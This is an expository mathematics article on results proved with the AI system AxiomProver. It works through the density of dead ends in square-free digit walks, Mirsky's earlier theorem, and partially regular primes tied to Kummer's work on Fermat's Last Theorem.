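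Axiom stresses that the proof is not a one-liner and needs intermediate identities, careful expansions and much bookkeeping. A formal proof does have to spell all of this out, but the mathematical idea is short. Chen and colleagues picked the conjecture partly because they expected, correctly, that a proof would need little of the theory of semigroups or syzygies. AxiomProver's success is therefore good evidence that it can find and complete an argument with power series, but not much evidence of how it would handle a problem that needs deep theory.

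Fel's conjecture probably stayed open because so few people knew about it. It had no reputation for being hard, which Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, commenting in Scientific American on a different problem, suggested can keep people from spending time on a question. He expected AI systems to find more easy solutions of this kind. Specialists did consider the answer to Fel's conjecture worth publishing, and Chen and colleagues' proof appeared in the *Journal of Combinatorial Theory, Series A* in 2026. The same journal had published the paper by Amdeberhan and colleagues.

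## Dead ends: square-free numbers that no digit can extend

Each step of a digit walk appends one digit on the right, and every number along the way must be square-free. From 5, a walk can step to 51, 53, 55, 57, 58 or 59. The other four digits fail because 25 divides 50, 9 divides 54, and 4 divides both 52 and 56. A walk that goes 5, 51, 519 can continue to 5190 = 2 × 3 × 5 × 173.

A dead end is a square-free number from which no step is possible. Axiom asked AxiomProver how common dead ends are, not whether a walk can go on forever.

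### Can a walk go on forever?

The question about walks began with primes. From 3 one can walk to 31 and then 317, but appending any digit to 317 gives a composite number. Only 83 primes stay prime however many digits one removes from the right, and the largest is 73939133, so a prime walk from a one-digit number contains at most eight primes. Primes also become rarer as numbers grow, so Miller and colleagues doubted that any prime walk is infinite. Square-free numbers remain about 61% of all numbers, and the group expected that an infinite walk through them exists. Their preprint of 29 October 2020, written with students in the Polymath REU research programme, already asked both questions. The journal *Integers* published the final version of *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences* in September 2024.

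Walks along sparser sequences provably end. The walk 1, 16, 169 along the squares stops at 169, and no walk along the squares is infinite if each step appends one digit. Kominers (2025), in *Uniform Bounds for Digit-Appending Fibonacci Walks*, proved a similar result for the Fibonacci numbers, in every base and with up to N digits per step, for any fixed N. Once the numbers are large, the appended digits would have to form a Fibonacci number too large to fit in N digits. Whether infinite walks exist can depend on this limit. Along the powers of 2, for example, they exist only if the number of appended digits can keep growing.

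That last example comes from *On digit-appending walks along linear recurrences* (October 2026), by Mosahab, Boyyakar and colleagues, including Kominers and Miller. The paper reviews the earlier work on walks but doesn't mention an answer for square-free numbers, so the question still seems to be open.

The numerical evidence favours an infinite walk. Miller and colleagues counted the square-free numbers that a walk can reach from a one-digit start:

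| Digits | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reachable numbers | 6 | 39 | 251 | 1,601 | 10,143 | 64,166 | 405,938 | 2,568,499 |

The number of walks grows by a factor of about 6.3 with each digit. If it never drops to zero, an infinite walk exists. We can build one by choosing a first digit that begins arbitrarily long walks, then a second digit that keeps arbitrarily long walks possible, and so on. Some choice always works because each step has only finitely many. A proof that the number of walks stays positive is still missing.

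### A number with no way forward

Some walks do get stuck. Miller and colleagues give the example 231546210170694222, which is square-free and remains so however many digits one removes from the right. A walk from 2 can therefore reach it, but can't go any further:

| Digit appended | Square that divides the new number |
|---|---|
| 0, 4 or 8 | 4 |
| 1 | 121 = 11² |
| 2 | 361 = 19² |
| 3 | 49 = 7² |
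| 5 | 25 |
| 6 | 9 |
| 7 | 169 = 13² |
| 9 | 289 = 17² |

Knowing the density of dead ends is not enough to tell whether an infinite walk exists. An infinite walk visits only one number of each length, so it could avoid the dead ends even if they were common. Also, a number that isn't a dead end may still not be part of an infinite walk, because all its extensions may lead to dead ends a few digits later.

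### The random model

Since the real question is hard, Miller and colleagues studied a random version of it. In their model, each extension is square-free with probability p = 6/π² ≈ 0.6079, independently of the others. The value of p is the actual proportion of numbers that are square-free, but the independence is an assumption.

A given extension fails with probability 1 − p ≈ 0.3921. The probability that all ten fail is

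(1 − 6/π²)¹⁰ ≈ 8.584 × 10⁻⁵.

A dead end must be square-free, so its predicted density among all positive integers is this number times 0.6079, which is about 5.218 × 10⁻⁵, or about one number in 19,000.

The model also predicts how often a number has no infinite walk. Let Pₖ be the probability that the longest walk from a given square-free number visits at most k numbers, including the first. P₁ is the probability of an immediate dead end, 8.584 × 10⁻⁵. For larger k, each of the ten digits must either fail at once, with probability 1 − p, or succeed and lead to a number whose own longest walk visits at most k − 1 numbers, with probability p × Pₖ₋₁. So

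Pₖ = (1 − p + p·Pₖ₋₁)¹⁰.

This gives P₂ ≈ 8.59501 × 10⁻⁵ and P₃ ≈ 8.59502 × 10⁻⁵, after which the values barely change. Their limit is the probability that all walks from the number eventually stop. Mathematicians call it the extinction probability, because the same calculation gives the chance that a family line dies out when each member has a random number of children. Here a number has 6.08 "children" on average, so a family that survives the first step grows quickly and almost never dies out. Immediate dead ends therefore account for more than 99.8% of the extinction probability.

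In the model, an infinite walk exists from a given square-free number with probability about 0.99991. But finding one requires choosing digits well, because someone who appends random digits to actual square-free numbers visits only about 2.7 numbers on average before a digit produces a number that is not square-free.

Miller and colleagues knew that their independence assumption was not exactly right. They found that, among the numbers up to a million, a random extension of a square-free number is square-free about 63.1% of the time, compared with about 57.1% for any other number. The first figure explains why the count of reachable numbers grows by a factor of 6.3 instead of 6.08. These differences are too small to suggest how badly the model does on dead ends.

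### The true density

Chen and colleagues proved that the density of dead ends is about 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, so the model's prediction is about 40,000 times too large. The model predicts about 52 million dead ends up to a trillion, while the true density corresponds to about 1,300. The prediction is too large mainly because 4, the square that most often divides a number, never divides a number that ends in an odd digit.

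The correction makes infinite walks look more likely, because nearly all the extinction probability in the model comes from immediate dead ends. Real dead ends are far rarer than those in the model. This is still not a proof, because it doesn't establish anything about the particular numbers a walk visits.

Chen and colleagues' theorem covers every base b ≥ 2. In each base, the density of dead ends is a finite sum of Euler products with alternating signs. An Euler product is an infinite product with one factor for each prime. For example, the density of the square-free numbers is 3/4 × 8/9 × 24/25 × …. In base 10, the sum has 1,024 products, one for each subset of the ten digits.

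### Mirsky's theorem of 1947

After Chen and colleagues posted their paper, the number theorist Kannan Soundararajan told them that Leon Mirsky had proved the result in 1947, in a five-page note in the *Quarterly Journal of Mathematics*. They added a notice to the paper acknowledging this and said they would not submit the paper to a journal.

Mirsky, in *On the Frequency of Pairs of Square-Free Numbers with a Given Difference*, a paper from 1949, summarises the earlier theorem. Take any distinct whole numbers k₁, …, kₛ. The number of n up to x for which n + k₁, …, n + kₛ are all square-free is

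Ax + O(x^(2/3 + ε)),

where ε can be any positive number, however small. The constant A is an Euler product. Its factor for a prime p is the share of remainders modulo p² that n can have without making any of the numbers n + kᵢ a multiple of p². For n and n + 1, two remainders are forbidden for each prime, so A is the product of all the factors 1 − 2/p², which is about 0.3226. In other words, about 32% of all pairs of neighbouring numbers consist of two square-free numbers. (The 1947 theorem also covers numbers that no cube, fourth power or other fixed higher power of a prime divides.)

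The theorem counts cases where every number in a list is square-free, but at a dead end all the extensions have to fail. Inclusion–exclusion, which alternately subtracts and adds back overlapping cases, connects the two. Base 2 shows how, because there are only two digits. The extensions of N are 2N and 2N + 1, and there are four densities to compute:

| Numbers that must all be square-free | Density |
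|---|---|
| N | 0.60793 |
| N and 2N | 0.40528 |
| N and 2N + 1 | 0.48395 |
| N, 2N and 2N + 1 | 0.32263 |

The dead ends are the square-free N that remain after removing those for which 2N is square-free and those for which 2N + 1 is. Subtracting both densities removes the numbers in the last row twice, so their density is added back once. This gives 0.60793 − 0.40528 − 0.48395 + 0.32263 = 0.04133, so about 4% of all positive integers are dead ends in base 2. The smallest is 22, since 44 is a multiple of 4 and 45 is a multiple of 9. Under the independence model, the density would be 0.6079 × 0.3921² ≈ 0.093, more than twice the true value. In base 10 the same procedure combines the 1,024 densities.

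The theorem in Mirsky's summary concerns n + k₁, n + k₂ and so on, so it does not directly cover the dead-end problem, which compares N with 10N + d. Multiplying N by ten changes the factors for the primes 2 and 5, but for any other prime p each digit still forbids exactly one remainder modulo p², so the method carries over. Mirsky remarks in the 1949 paper that a similar method works for pairs of the form q₁n + k₁ and q₂n + k₂, such as N and 10N + d.

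Such densities were known to exist even earlier. According to *On a Diophantine Inequality with Primes Yielding Square-Free Sums with Given Numbers* (2025), S. S. Pillai found an asymptotic formula in 1936 for the number of n up to x for which n + a₁, …, n + aₛ are all square-free, with an error of O(x/log x). Mirsky sharpened and generalised the result.

Both older error terms are smaller than the O(X/√(log X)) in Chen and colleagues' count of dead ends. The difference matters a great deal for dead ends because the main term is so small. If the constants hidden in the O-notation were 1 and ε were negligible, an error of x^(2/3) would fall below the main term once x had about 27 digits, while an error of X/√(log X) would do so only once X had about 2.5 × 10¹⁷ digits.

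### What was forgotten, and what remains

Mosahab and colleagues describe Mirsky's work as "seemingly-forgotten". The people working on digit walks had missed it, but specialists in the gaps between square-free numbers knew of it. Cellarosi (2026), in *Density of large holes among power-free lattice points*, credits Mirsky with proving that every fixed finite pattern of this kind has a density, given by inclusion–exclusion. These gaps are closely related to dead ends, because if N is a dead end, none of the ten consecutive numbers from 10N to 10N + 9 is square-free. Mathematicians have studied such runs since the middle of the twentieth century.

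Square-free numbers also have a random model. As Cellarosi explains, Geoffrey Grimmett's version picks one random remainder modulo p² for each prime p, independently of the other primes, and crosses out every number with that remainder. The probability of any finite pattern of crossed-out and surviving numbers equals the density of the corresponding pattern of non-square-free and square-free numbers among the integers. Miller and colleagues had assumed independence between digits rather than between primes.

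Chen and colleagues' claim of novelty therefore fails for the general theorem, though not for its application to digit walks. The value 1.317 × 10⁻⁹ corrects a prediction from a model that dates only from 2020. AxiomProver had to find the answer as well as prove it. The problem asked for a formula for the density in every base without giving one, and Chen and colleagues note in their published files that AxiomProver computed the formula itself. It then wrote a complete proof in Lean. Since the underlying method was at least 79 years old, this is evidence that the system can carry out a known kind of argument without guidance, but not that it can invent a new one.

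## How the density of dead ends is found

The proof of the density formula works one prime at a time. For each prime p, the remainder of N modulo p² determines whether p² divides N or any of its extensions, and the remainders for different primes are independent. The random model wrongly treated the ten digits as independent. In base 2, which has only two digits, one can find the density by hand.

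### Base 2 by hand

Appending a binary digit to a square-free number N gives 2N or 2N + 1. If N is odd, 2N is also square-free and the walk can continue. If N is even, 2N is a multiple of 4, so it is not square-free. A dead end in base 2 is therefore an even square-free number N for which 2N + 1 is not square-free.

Every even square-free number is twice an odd square-free number, so there are as many even ones up to X as odd ones up to X/2. The even ones therefore make up one third of all square-free numbers, and their density is (1/3)(6/π²) = 0.202642.

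From these we have to remove the numbers N for which 2N + 1 is also square-free. Any such N leaves remainder 2 on division by 4, which is true of 1/4 of all numbers. Each odd prime p then rules out two remainders modulo p². One is 0, where p² divides N, and the other is (p² − 1)/2, where p² divides 2N + 1. For p = 3 these are 0 and 4. The density of the numbers to remove is

1/4 × 7/9 × 23/25 × 47/49 × … = 0.161317.

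The dead ends have density 0.202642 − 0.161317 = 0.041325, which matches the value found for base 2 by adding four densities. There are four dead ends up to 100 (22, 58, 62 and 94), compared with the 4.13 expected from the density.

### From ten failures to 1,024 simpler counts

With ten digits it is easier to start from an equation. Let s(n) be 1 if n is square-free and 0 if it isn't. (Number theorists write s(n) as μ(n)², the square of the Möbius function.) The product

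s(N) × (1 − s(10N)) × (1 − s(10N + 1)) × … × (1 − s(10N + 9))

is 1 if N is a dead end and 0 otherwise.

Chen and colleagues expand this product. Each of the ten brackets contributes either 1 or −s(10N + d), so the expansion has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 terms, one for every set S of digits. The term for S is nonzero only if N and all its extensions by digits in S are square-free. It is then +1 if S has an even number of digits and −1 if it has an odd number.

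For N = 5, the extensions by 1, 3, 5, 7, 8 and 9 are square-free. These six digits have 64 subsets, 32 of even size and 32 of odd size, so the terms cancel. The terms also cancel for any other square-free number with at least one square-free extension. At a dead end, only the empty set gives a nonzero term, and the total is 1.

Adding up over all N from 1 to X gives the number of dead ends,

D(X) = Σ (−1)^|S| × Q_S(X),

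where |S| is the number of digits in S and Q_S(X) counts the N up to X for which N and all its extensions by digits in S are square-free. This is inclusion–exclusion. It replaces one count by 1,024, but each of them is easier. A number is square-free if it passes a separate test for every prime, whereas it fails to be square-free as soon as any one prime square divides it. Q_S(X) involves only numbers that pass, so we can treat the primes separately.

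### Counting remainders

Take S = {1, 3}, so that N, 10N + 1 and 10N + 3 must all be square-free. Modulo 49, this rules out three remainders of N:

- 0, where 49 divides N
- 44, where 49 divides 10N + 1, as in 441 = 9 × 49
- 34, where 49 divides 10N + 3, as in 343 = 7 × 49

The other 46 remainders are allowed. Let ν_p(S) be the number of remainders modulo p² that S rules out, so here ν₇(S) = 3.

Every prime p from 7 upwards behaves the same way. Since 10 shares no factor with p, each digit rules out exactly one remainder of N modulo p². Different digits rule out different remainders, because two extensions of N differ by at most 9 and so cannot both be multiples of p². The digit 0 rules out no new remainder, because p² divides 10N only if it divides N. So ν_p(S) is 1 plus the number of nonzero digits in S.

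The primes 2, 3 and 5 need separate treatment. We say that p² blocks the digit d if p² divides 10N + d. The table covers only those N not divisible by 4, 9 or 25.

| Square | Remainder of N | Digits it blocks |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 or 3 modulo 4 | 2 and 6 |
| 4 | 2 modulo 4 | 0, 4 and 8 |
| 9 | r modulo 9, with r from 1 to 8 | 9 − r |
| 25 | 0 modulo 5 | 0 |
| 25 | 2 modulo 5 | 5 |
| 25 | 1, 3 or 4 modulo 5 | none |

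When d is odd, 10N + d is odd, so it is not divisible by 4. Modulo 9, 10N + d has the same remainder as N + d, so exactly one digit d makes it divisible by 9. It can be divisible by 25 only if d is 0 or 5. For d = 0, this happens when 2N is a multiple of 5, and for d = 5, when 2N + 1 is a multiple of 5.

For S = {1, 3}, the squares 4 and 25 rule out only the remainder 0, and 9 rules out 0, 6 and 8. This leaves 3 of the 4 remainders modulo 4, 6 of the 9 modulo 9 and 24 of the 25 modulo 25.

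The Chinese remainder theorem allows us to multiply these shares. If several moduli have no common factors in pairs, every combination of remainders corresponds to exactly one remainder modulo their product. For example, remainder 2 modulo 4 and remainder 3 modulo 9 together mean remainder 30 modulo 36. So 3 × 6 = 18 of the 36 remainders modulo 36 are allowed, and 3 × 6 × 24 × 46 = 19,872 of the 44,100 remainders modulo 4 × 9 × 25 × 49. Including the larger primes gives

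3/4 × 6/9 × 24/25 × 46/49 × 118/121 × … ≈ 0.4107.

So N, 10N + 1 and 10N + 3 are all square-free for about 41% of all N. If the three conditions were independent, the share would be 0.6079³, or about 22%.

### The large primes and the error term

The Chinese remainder theorem works for finitely many primes at a time, but the product has infinitely many factors. Chen and colleagues therefore use a sieve, choosing a cutoff z and first testing N only against primes up to z.

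Let M be the product of p² over these primes. Each allowed remainder modulo M has X/M + O(1) members up to X. There are at most M allowed remainders, so their errors add up to O(M).

Some numbers pass this sieve even though the square of a prime above z divides N or one of the extensions in question. For each prime p above z, and each of the at most eleven numbers involved, p² divides that number for X/p² + O(1) values of N. The sum of 1/p² over these primes is smaller than the sum of 1/n² over all whole numbers n above z, which is at most 1/z because 1/n² is less than 1/(n − 1) − 1/n and these differences telescope. The O(1) terms add up to O(√X), because the square of a prime above √(10X + 9) is too large to divide any of the numbers. The sieve therefore lets through at most O(X/z + √X) extra numbers. Extending the product from the primes up to z to all primes changes the result by O(X/z),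 by the same bound on the sum of 1/p².

The total error is O(M + X/z + √X). Raising z makes X/z smaller but M much larger. Chen and colleagues let z grow like √(log X). Since M is at most z^(2z), its logarithm is at most 2z log z, which grows more slowly than log X. M is therefore negligible compared with X/z, and the total error is O(X/√(log X)), as the theorem states. This bound applies to each of the 1,024 counts, and adding them up changes only the constant.

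This cutoff is much lower than it needs to be. For X = 10¹⁰⁰ it is about 15, so the sieve uses only the six primes up to 13, and M is 30,030², or about 9 × 10⁸. A cutoff of z = (log X)/3 would also work. The product of the primes up to z is less than 4ᶻ, so M would be at most 16ᶻ, or about X^0.92. This would reduce the error to O(X/log X), the size Pillai had reached in 1936.

Actual errors appear to be far smaller still. *A087618* (Weisstein, 2003), an entry in the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), lists 3,226,340,896 pairs of consecutive square-free numbers n and n + 1 for n up to 10¹⁰. The density gives 3,226,340,989, a difference of 93, while X/√(log X) is about two billion. According to *On the distribution of consecutive square-free numbers of the form [αn], [αn]+1* (2019), Carlitz had proved an error of O(X^(2/3 + ε)) for such pairs by 1932, and Mirsky, Heath-Brown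 and Reuss later improved it. *Pairs of k-free Numbers, consecutive square-full Numbers* (2012) explains that the exponent 2/3 needs only elementary arguments, but getting below 1/2 would probably take "radically new ideas". Any error that grows more slowly than X is enough to prove that dead ends have a density.

### The constant and its numerical value

Putting the densities for all sets S together gives

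**c = Σ (−1)^|S| × Π (1 − ν_p(S)/p²),**

where the sum runs over the 1,024 sets of digits and the product over all primes. This is the alternating sum of Euler products in the theorem.

The formula is hard to evaluate accurately because its terms almost cancel. The product for the empty set is 0.6079, but the total is only 1.317 × 10⁻⁹, so an error in the ninth decimal place of a single product would ruin the answer. For primes from 7 upwards, a set's factor depends only on its size, from 0 to 10, and whether it contains the digit 0. Chen and colleagues group the sets by these two properties, so they need 22 products over these primes instead of 1,024.

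The logarithm of each product is calculated from the sums of 1/p², 1/p⁴, 1/p⁶ and so on over the primes from 7 upwards. These sums shrink quickly, starting with 0.0511, 0.00055 and 0.0000093, so a few dozen of them give far more accuracy than is lost to the cancellation.

Eight products are in fact enough. For primes from 7 upwards, only the number of nonzero digits in S matters. We can also sort the numbers N by which digits 4, 9 and 25 block, and use inclusion–exclusion only for the digits that remain. Let Wₐ be the product of 1 − a/p² over the primes from 7 upwards. If five nonzero digits remain, the proportion of dead ends among such N is

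W₁ − 5W₂ + 10W₃ − 10W₄ + 5W₅ − W₆ ≈ 4.14 × 10⁻⁸.

The cases with six and seven remaining digits have similar formulas, which end with W₇ and W₈.

| Digits that 4, 9 and 25 leave unblocked | Share of all N | Proportion of these that are dead ends | Contribution to the density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five | 1/36 | 4.14 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.151 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Six | 59/300 | 8.39 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.165 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Seven | 3/50 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.001 × 10⁻⁹ |

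The contributions add up to 1.317 × 10⁻⁹. The remaining 72% of all numbers cannot be dead ends. Each such number N either is divisible by 4, 9 or 25, and so not square-free, or shares no factor with 10. If N is square-free and shares no factor with 10, then 10N is also square-free, so a walk can continue with the digit 0.

### Why the independence model fails

In the model, each digit fails with probability 39%, independently of the others. Most of that 39% comes from the square 4, which divides a quarter of all numbers but can make only even digits fail. In *Walking to Infinity Along Some Number Theory sequences*, Miller and colleagues had already noticed that random walks append some digits more often than others. In walks from six-digit starting numbers, 9 made up 14.6% of the appended digits, but 2 and 6 only 5.3% each. They explained the differences by remainders modulo 4, 9 and 25,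 but didn't adjust their estimate for dead ends.

Together, the squares 4, 9 and 25 can block at most five digits. They block five when 4 blocks 0, 4 and 8, 25 blocks 5, and 9 blocks one other digit. The square of a larger prime can block only one digit, so the remaining five digits need five different primes, each at least 7.

The 18-digit dead end 231546210170694222 reaches this limit:

- It is even but not a multiple of 4, so 4 blocks 0, 4 and 8.
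- It ends in 2, so its remainder modulo 5 is 2 and 25 blocks 5.
- Its digits add up to 57, so its remainder modulo 9 is 3 and 9 blocks 6.
- The squares of 7, 11, 13, 17 and 19 block the other five digits.

The last five primes are the smallest ones available. By the Chinese remainder theorem, the eight squares fix the remainder of N modulo 900 × (7 × 11 × 13 × 17 × 19)², which is about 9.4 × 10¹³. Any other square-free number with the same remainder is also a dead end, because the same squares block the same digits. There are infinitely many such numbers, and they have positive density.

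As the table of contributions shows, about 87% of dead ends are of this kind, with only five digits left for the larger primes. About 88% of dead ends have 2 as their last digit, since an even number that isn't a multiple of 4 loses the digit 5 only if it ends in 2.

The model fails mainly because it spreads the effect of the small squares 4, 9 and 25 evenly over all ten digits. Chen and colleagues instead attribute the gap between the model and the true density to the fact that a larger prime square can block only one digit, so many different squares have to be involved. A given nonzero digit has only about a 5% chance of being blocked by a prime from 7 upwards, compared with the model's 39% for any failure. If we treat 4, 9 and 25 exactly but let the larger primes block each remaining digit independently with this 5% chance, the density is about 1.2 × 10⁻⁸, about 4,300 times smaller than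 the model's prediction. Requiring different primes for different digits reduces it by a further factor of about 9.

Michael R. Peake did the same kind of calculation before anyone proposed the random model. In a 2017 comment on OEIS's *A256013*, he used inclusion–exclusion to estimate that none of the eight numbers from 9n + 1 to 9n + 8 is square-free for about one n in 92.6 million. Two of the eight are always multiples of 4, and each of the other six must be divisible by the square of a different prime, 5 or larger. The smallest example is n = 24,574,158, where the squares of 5, 7, 11, 13, 31 and 37 divide those six numbers.

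### Other bases

The proof also works in any other base b. Only the primes that divide b, and those whose squares are smaller than b, need separate treatment. In a prime base, every dead end is a multiple of b, because appending 0 to a square-free number that is not a multiple of b gives another square-free number.

Chen and colleagues calculate the density for four prime bases. The table compares their values with those of the independence model, 0.6079 × 0.3921ᵇ.

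| Base | True density | Independence model | Model divided by true density | Fewest digits that 4, 9 and 25 leave unblocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.133 × 10⁻² | 9.345 × 10⁻² | 2.3 | 0 |
| 3 | 9.448 × 10⁻³ | 3.664 × 10⁻² | 3.9 | 0 |
| 5 | 8.164 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.632 × 10⁻³ | 69 | 2 |
| 7 | 3.080 × 10⁻⁶ | 8.658 × 10⁻⁴ | 281 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.317 × 10⁻⁹ | 5.218 × 10⁻⁵ | 39,600 | 5 |

In bases 2 and 3, the small squares alone can block every digit, and the model is wrong only by a factor of 2 to 4. In base 5, at least two digits need larger primes, and the model is wrong by a factor of 69. In base 7, at least three digits need them, and the factor is 281. Base 10 has only three more digits than base 7, but it needs at least five larger primes, so its dead ends are much rarer.

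## Partially regular primes: a question from the study of Fermat's Last Theorem

The fourth theorem concerns a shortened version of a test that Ernst Kummer devised around 1850 while working on Fermat's Last Theorem. Fermat's theorem is that xⁿ + yⁿ = zⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is larger than 2. A solution for an exponent n also gives one for every divisor of n, so once Fermat had proved the case n = 4 himself, only the odd prime exponents p remained. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor completed a proof for all exponents in the 1990s by very different methods. Kummer's test is still useful because it gives information about the number systems he worked in.

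### Kummer's approach

Let ζ be a complex number other than 1 whose p-th power is 1. Then the sum of two p-th powers splits into p factors:

xᵖ + yᵖ = (x + y)(x + ζy)(x + ζ²y)…(x + ζᵖ⁻¹y).

The factors belong to a number system called the cyclotomic integers, which consists of all sums of powers of ζ with whole-number coefficients.

If xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ, the product of these factors is a p-th power. When positive whole numbers without common factors multiply to a p-th power, each of them must be a p-th power too, because whole numbers factor into primes in only one way. If the cyclotomic integers also had unique factorization, each x + ζᵃy would be a p-th power times a unit, which is a divisor of 1. Kummer could derive a contradiction from that. (When p divides one of x, y and z, the factors can share a common factor, and the argument needs extra steps.)

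But unique factorization fails for p = 23 and for every larger prime. It also fails in a simpler number system, the numbers a + b√−5 with a and b integers. There, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5), and none of these four factors can be factored further.

Kummer remedied this by factoring numbers into "ideal numbers", which Richard Dedekind later developed into the modern notion of an ideal. In the example there are ideals P, Q and R such that 2 = P², 3 = QR, 1 + √−5 = PQ and 1 − √−5 = PR. Both factorizations of 6 are then the same product, P²QR, grouped in two ways. Ideals always factor uniquely, but some, including P, Q and R, do not come from actual numbers.

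The class group measures how many ideals fail to come from numbers. Two ideals belong to the same class if multiplying one of them by a number, possibly a fraction, gives the other. These classes form the class group, which is finite, and its size is the class number. If the class number is 1, every ideal comes from a number and factorization is unique. For the numbers a + b√−5, it is 2.

In Fermat's equation, unique factorization of ideals implies that x + ζᵃy generates the p-th power of some ideal I. Kummer needed I itself to be generated by a single number. Its p-th power is generated by x + ζᵃy, so the class of I becomes trivial when raised to the power p. If p does not divide the class number, which is the size of the group of ideal classes, only the trivial class has this property, and Kummer's argument works. Such primes are called regular.

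The class number is 3 for p = 23 and 9 for p = 31, so unique factorization fails for both primes, but they are regular. The class number for p = 37 is 37, so 37 is irregular. The only other irregular primes below 100 are 59 and 67, and Kummer's theorem covers all the remaining odd primes below 100.

### Bernoulli numbers and Kummer's test

Class numbers are hard to compute and grow quickly. For p = 67 the class number is already 853,513. Kummer found a way to decide whether p divides the class number without computing it, using the Bernoulli numbers, which are coefficients in formulas such as

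- 1² + 2² + … + n² = n³/3 + n²/2 + n/6
- 1⁴ + 2⁴ + … + n⁴ = n⁵/5 + n⁴/2 + n³/3 − n/30

The coefficient of n in the formula for 2k-th powers is B₂ₖ. The values after B₄ are as follows.

| B₆ | B₈ | B₁₀ | B₁₂ | B₁₄ | B₁₆ | B₁₈ | B₂₀ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/42 | −1/30 | 5/66 | −691/2730 | 7/6 | −3617/510 | 43867/798 | −174611/330 |

Kummer proved that an odd prime p is regular exactly when it divides none of the numerators of B₂, B₄, …, Bₚ₋₃. For example, 691 is irregular because it divides the numerator of B₁₂. The prime 7 divides the numerator of B₁₄ but is still regular, because the list for p = 7 ends at B₄.

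Kummer's hand calculations went up to 163, according to *Irregular primes to 163 million* (Buhler and Harvey, 2009). In *Irregular primes to two billion* (2016), Hart, Harvey and Ong applied the full test to all 105,097,564 odd primes below 2³¹.

### How common irregular primes are

The Danish mathematician K. L. Jensen proved in 1915 that there are infinitely many irregular primes. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many regular ones, although they seem to be more common.

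In 1964 Carl Ludwig Siegel predicted that about 39% of primes are irregular. The usual reasoning treats the remainder of each Bernoulli numerator modulo p as random, so that p divides it with probability 1/p. The probability that p divides none of the (p − 3)/2 numerators, and is therefore regular, is then (1 − 1/p)^((p − 3)/2). For large p this is close to 1/√e, or about 60.65%.

The computed primes fit this model well. About 60.66% of the primes below 2³¹ are regular. The model predicts that about six primes in this range divide eight of their numerators, and Hart and colleagues found four.

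Mathematicians can prove only a much weaker result. Florian Luca, Amalia Pizarro-Madariaga and Carl Pomerance showed in 2015 that the number of irregular primes up to X is at least roughly log log X/log log log X. For X = 10¹⁰⁰ this expression is about 3, but if Siegel's prediction is correct, more than a third of the primes up to X are irregular.

### The shortened test

A prime p is partially regular if it divides none of the numerators of B₂ₖ for even indices 2k from 2 up to

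√p/(log p)^α,

where α is a fixed number greater than 1/2. A larger α makes the range shorter and the condition weaker. For p near a million and α = 1, the limit is about 72. The shortened test then involves 36 numerators, compared with almost 500,000 in Kummer's test. The irregular prime 691 is partially regular for every permitted α, because its range ends at B₁₀ or earlier.

Angelo Genocchi had already shown in 1852 that checking a single numerator from Kummer's test can settle part of Fermat's Last Theorem. If p does not divide the numerator of Bₚ₋₃, then xᵖ + yᵖ = zᵖ has no solution in which p divides none of x, y and z. Only two primes are known to fail this condition, 16,843 and 2,124,679. Genocchi's index, p − 3, is the largest in Kummer's list, while partial regularity concerns the smallest indices.

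Chen and colleagues' theorem bounds the number of primes that fail the shortened test. For every α > 1/2 there is a constant C such that, for large X, **at most C·X/(log X)^(2α) primes up to X are not partially regular**. There are about X/log X primes up to X, so the share that fail is at most about C/(log X)^(2α − 1). This tends to zero, so almost all primes are partially regular. In another run, AxiomProver found that C = 10 works for every α.

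The share of primes that this bound allows to fail shrinks slowly as X grows. With C = 10 and α = 1, it is about 48% for primes up to a billion and about 4% for primes up to 10¹⁰⁰. With α = 0.51, it falls below 100% only when log X exceeds 10⁵⁰.

Far fewer primes probably fail. Under the random model with α = 1, a prime near a million has 36 chances to fail, each with a probability of about one in a million, so it fails with a probability of about one in 28,000. An irregular prime usually fails Kummer's test at a much larger index than the shortened test covers, so the theorem hardly helps with the old question about regular primes. It would still hold if every sufficiently large prime were irregular.

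### From Bernoulli numbers to pieces of the class group

The shortened test does give information about particular parts of the class group. Let A be the p-part of the class group, which consists of the classes whose order is a power of p. The prime p is regular exactly when A contains only the trivial class.

For each a from 1 to p − 1, replacing ζ by ζᵃ is a symmetry of the cyclotomic integers that also rearranges the classes in A. These symmetries split A into simpler pieces, much as the symmetry x → −x splits every function into an even and an odd part. Finding the even and odd parts requires dividing by 2. Here there are p − 1 symmetries, so we need to divide by p − 1, which is possible in A because p and p − 1 have no common factor.

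The result is p − 1 pieces, A₀, A₁, …, Aₚ₋₂, called eigenspaces. In Aⱼ, replacing ζ by ζᵃ has the same effect as raising each class to a fixed power congruent to aʲ modulo p.

By the Herbrand–Ribet theorem, for every even 2k from 2 to p − 3, the piece Aₚ₋₂ₖ is nontrivial exactly when p divides the numerator of the Bernoulli number B₂ₖ. Jacques Herbrand proved in 1932 that a nontrivial piece implies this divisibility, and Ken Ribet proved the converse in 1976. For example, 37 divides the numerator of B₃₂, so A₅ is nontrivial for p = 37. The class number is 37, which is prime, so A₅ is the whole class group.

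Since p is odd, p − 2k is also odd, so the theorem describes only the odd-numbered pieces. There is no comparable test for the even-numbered ones. Kummer suggested in an 1849 letter to Leopold Kronecker that they are always trivial. Harry Vandiver arrived at the same idea around 1920, and it is now called the Kummer–Vandiver conjecture.

Heinrich-Wolfgang Leopoldt's reflection theorem of 1958 connects the two halves. It shows that A₂ₖ needs no more generators than Aₚ₋₂ₖ. If the odd-numbered piece is trivial and needs no generators, its even-numbered partner must be trivial too. The steps for a partially regular prime are therefore:

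1. p does not divide the numerator of B₂ₖ, for any 2k in the range.
2. By Herbrand's theorem, Aₚ₋₂ₖ is trivial.
3. By Leopoldt's theorem, A₂ₖ is trivial.

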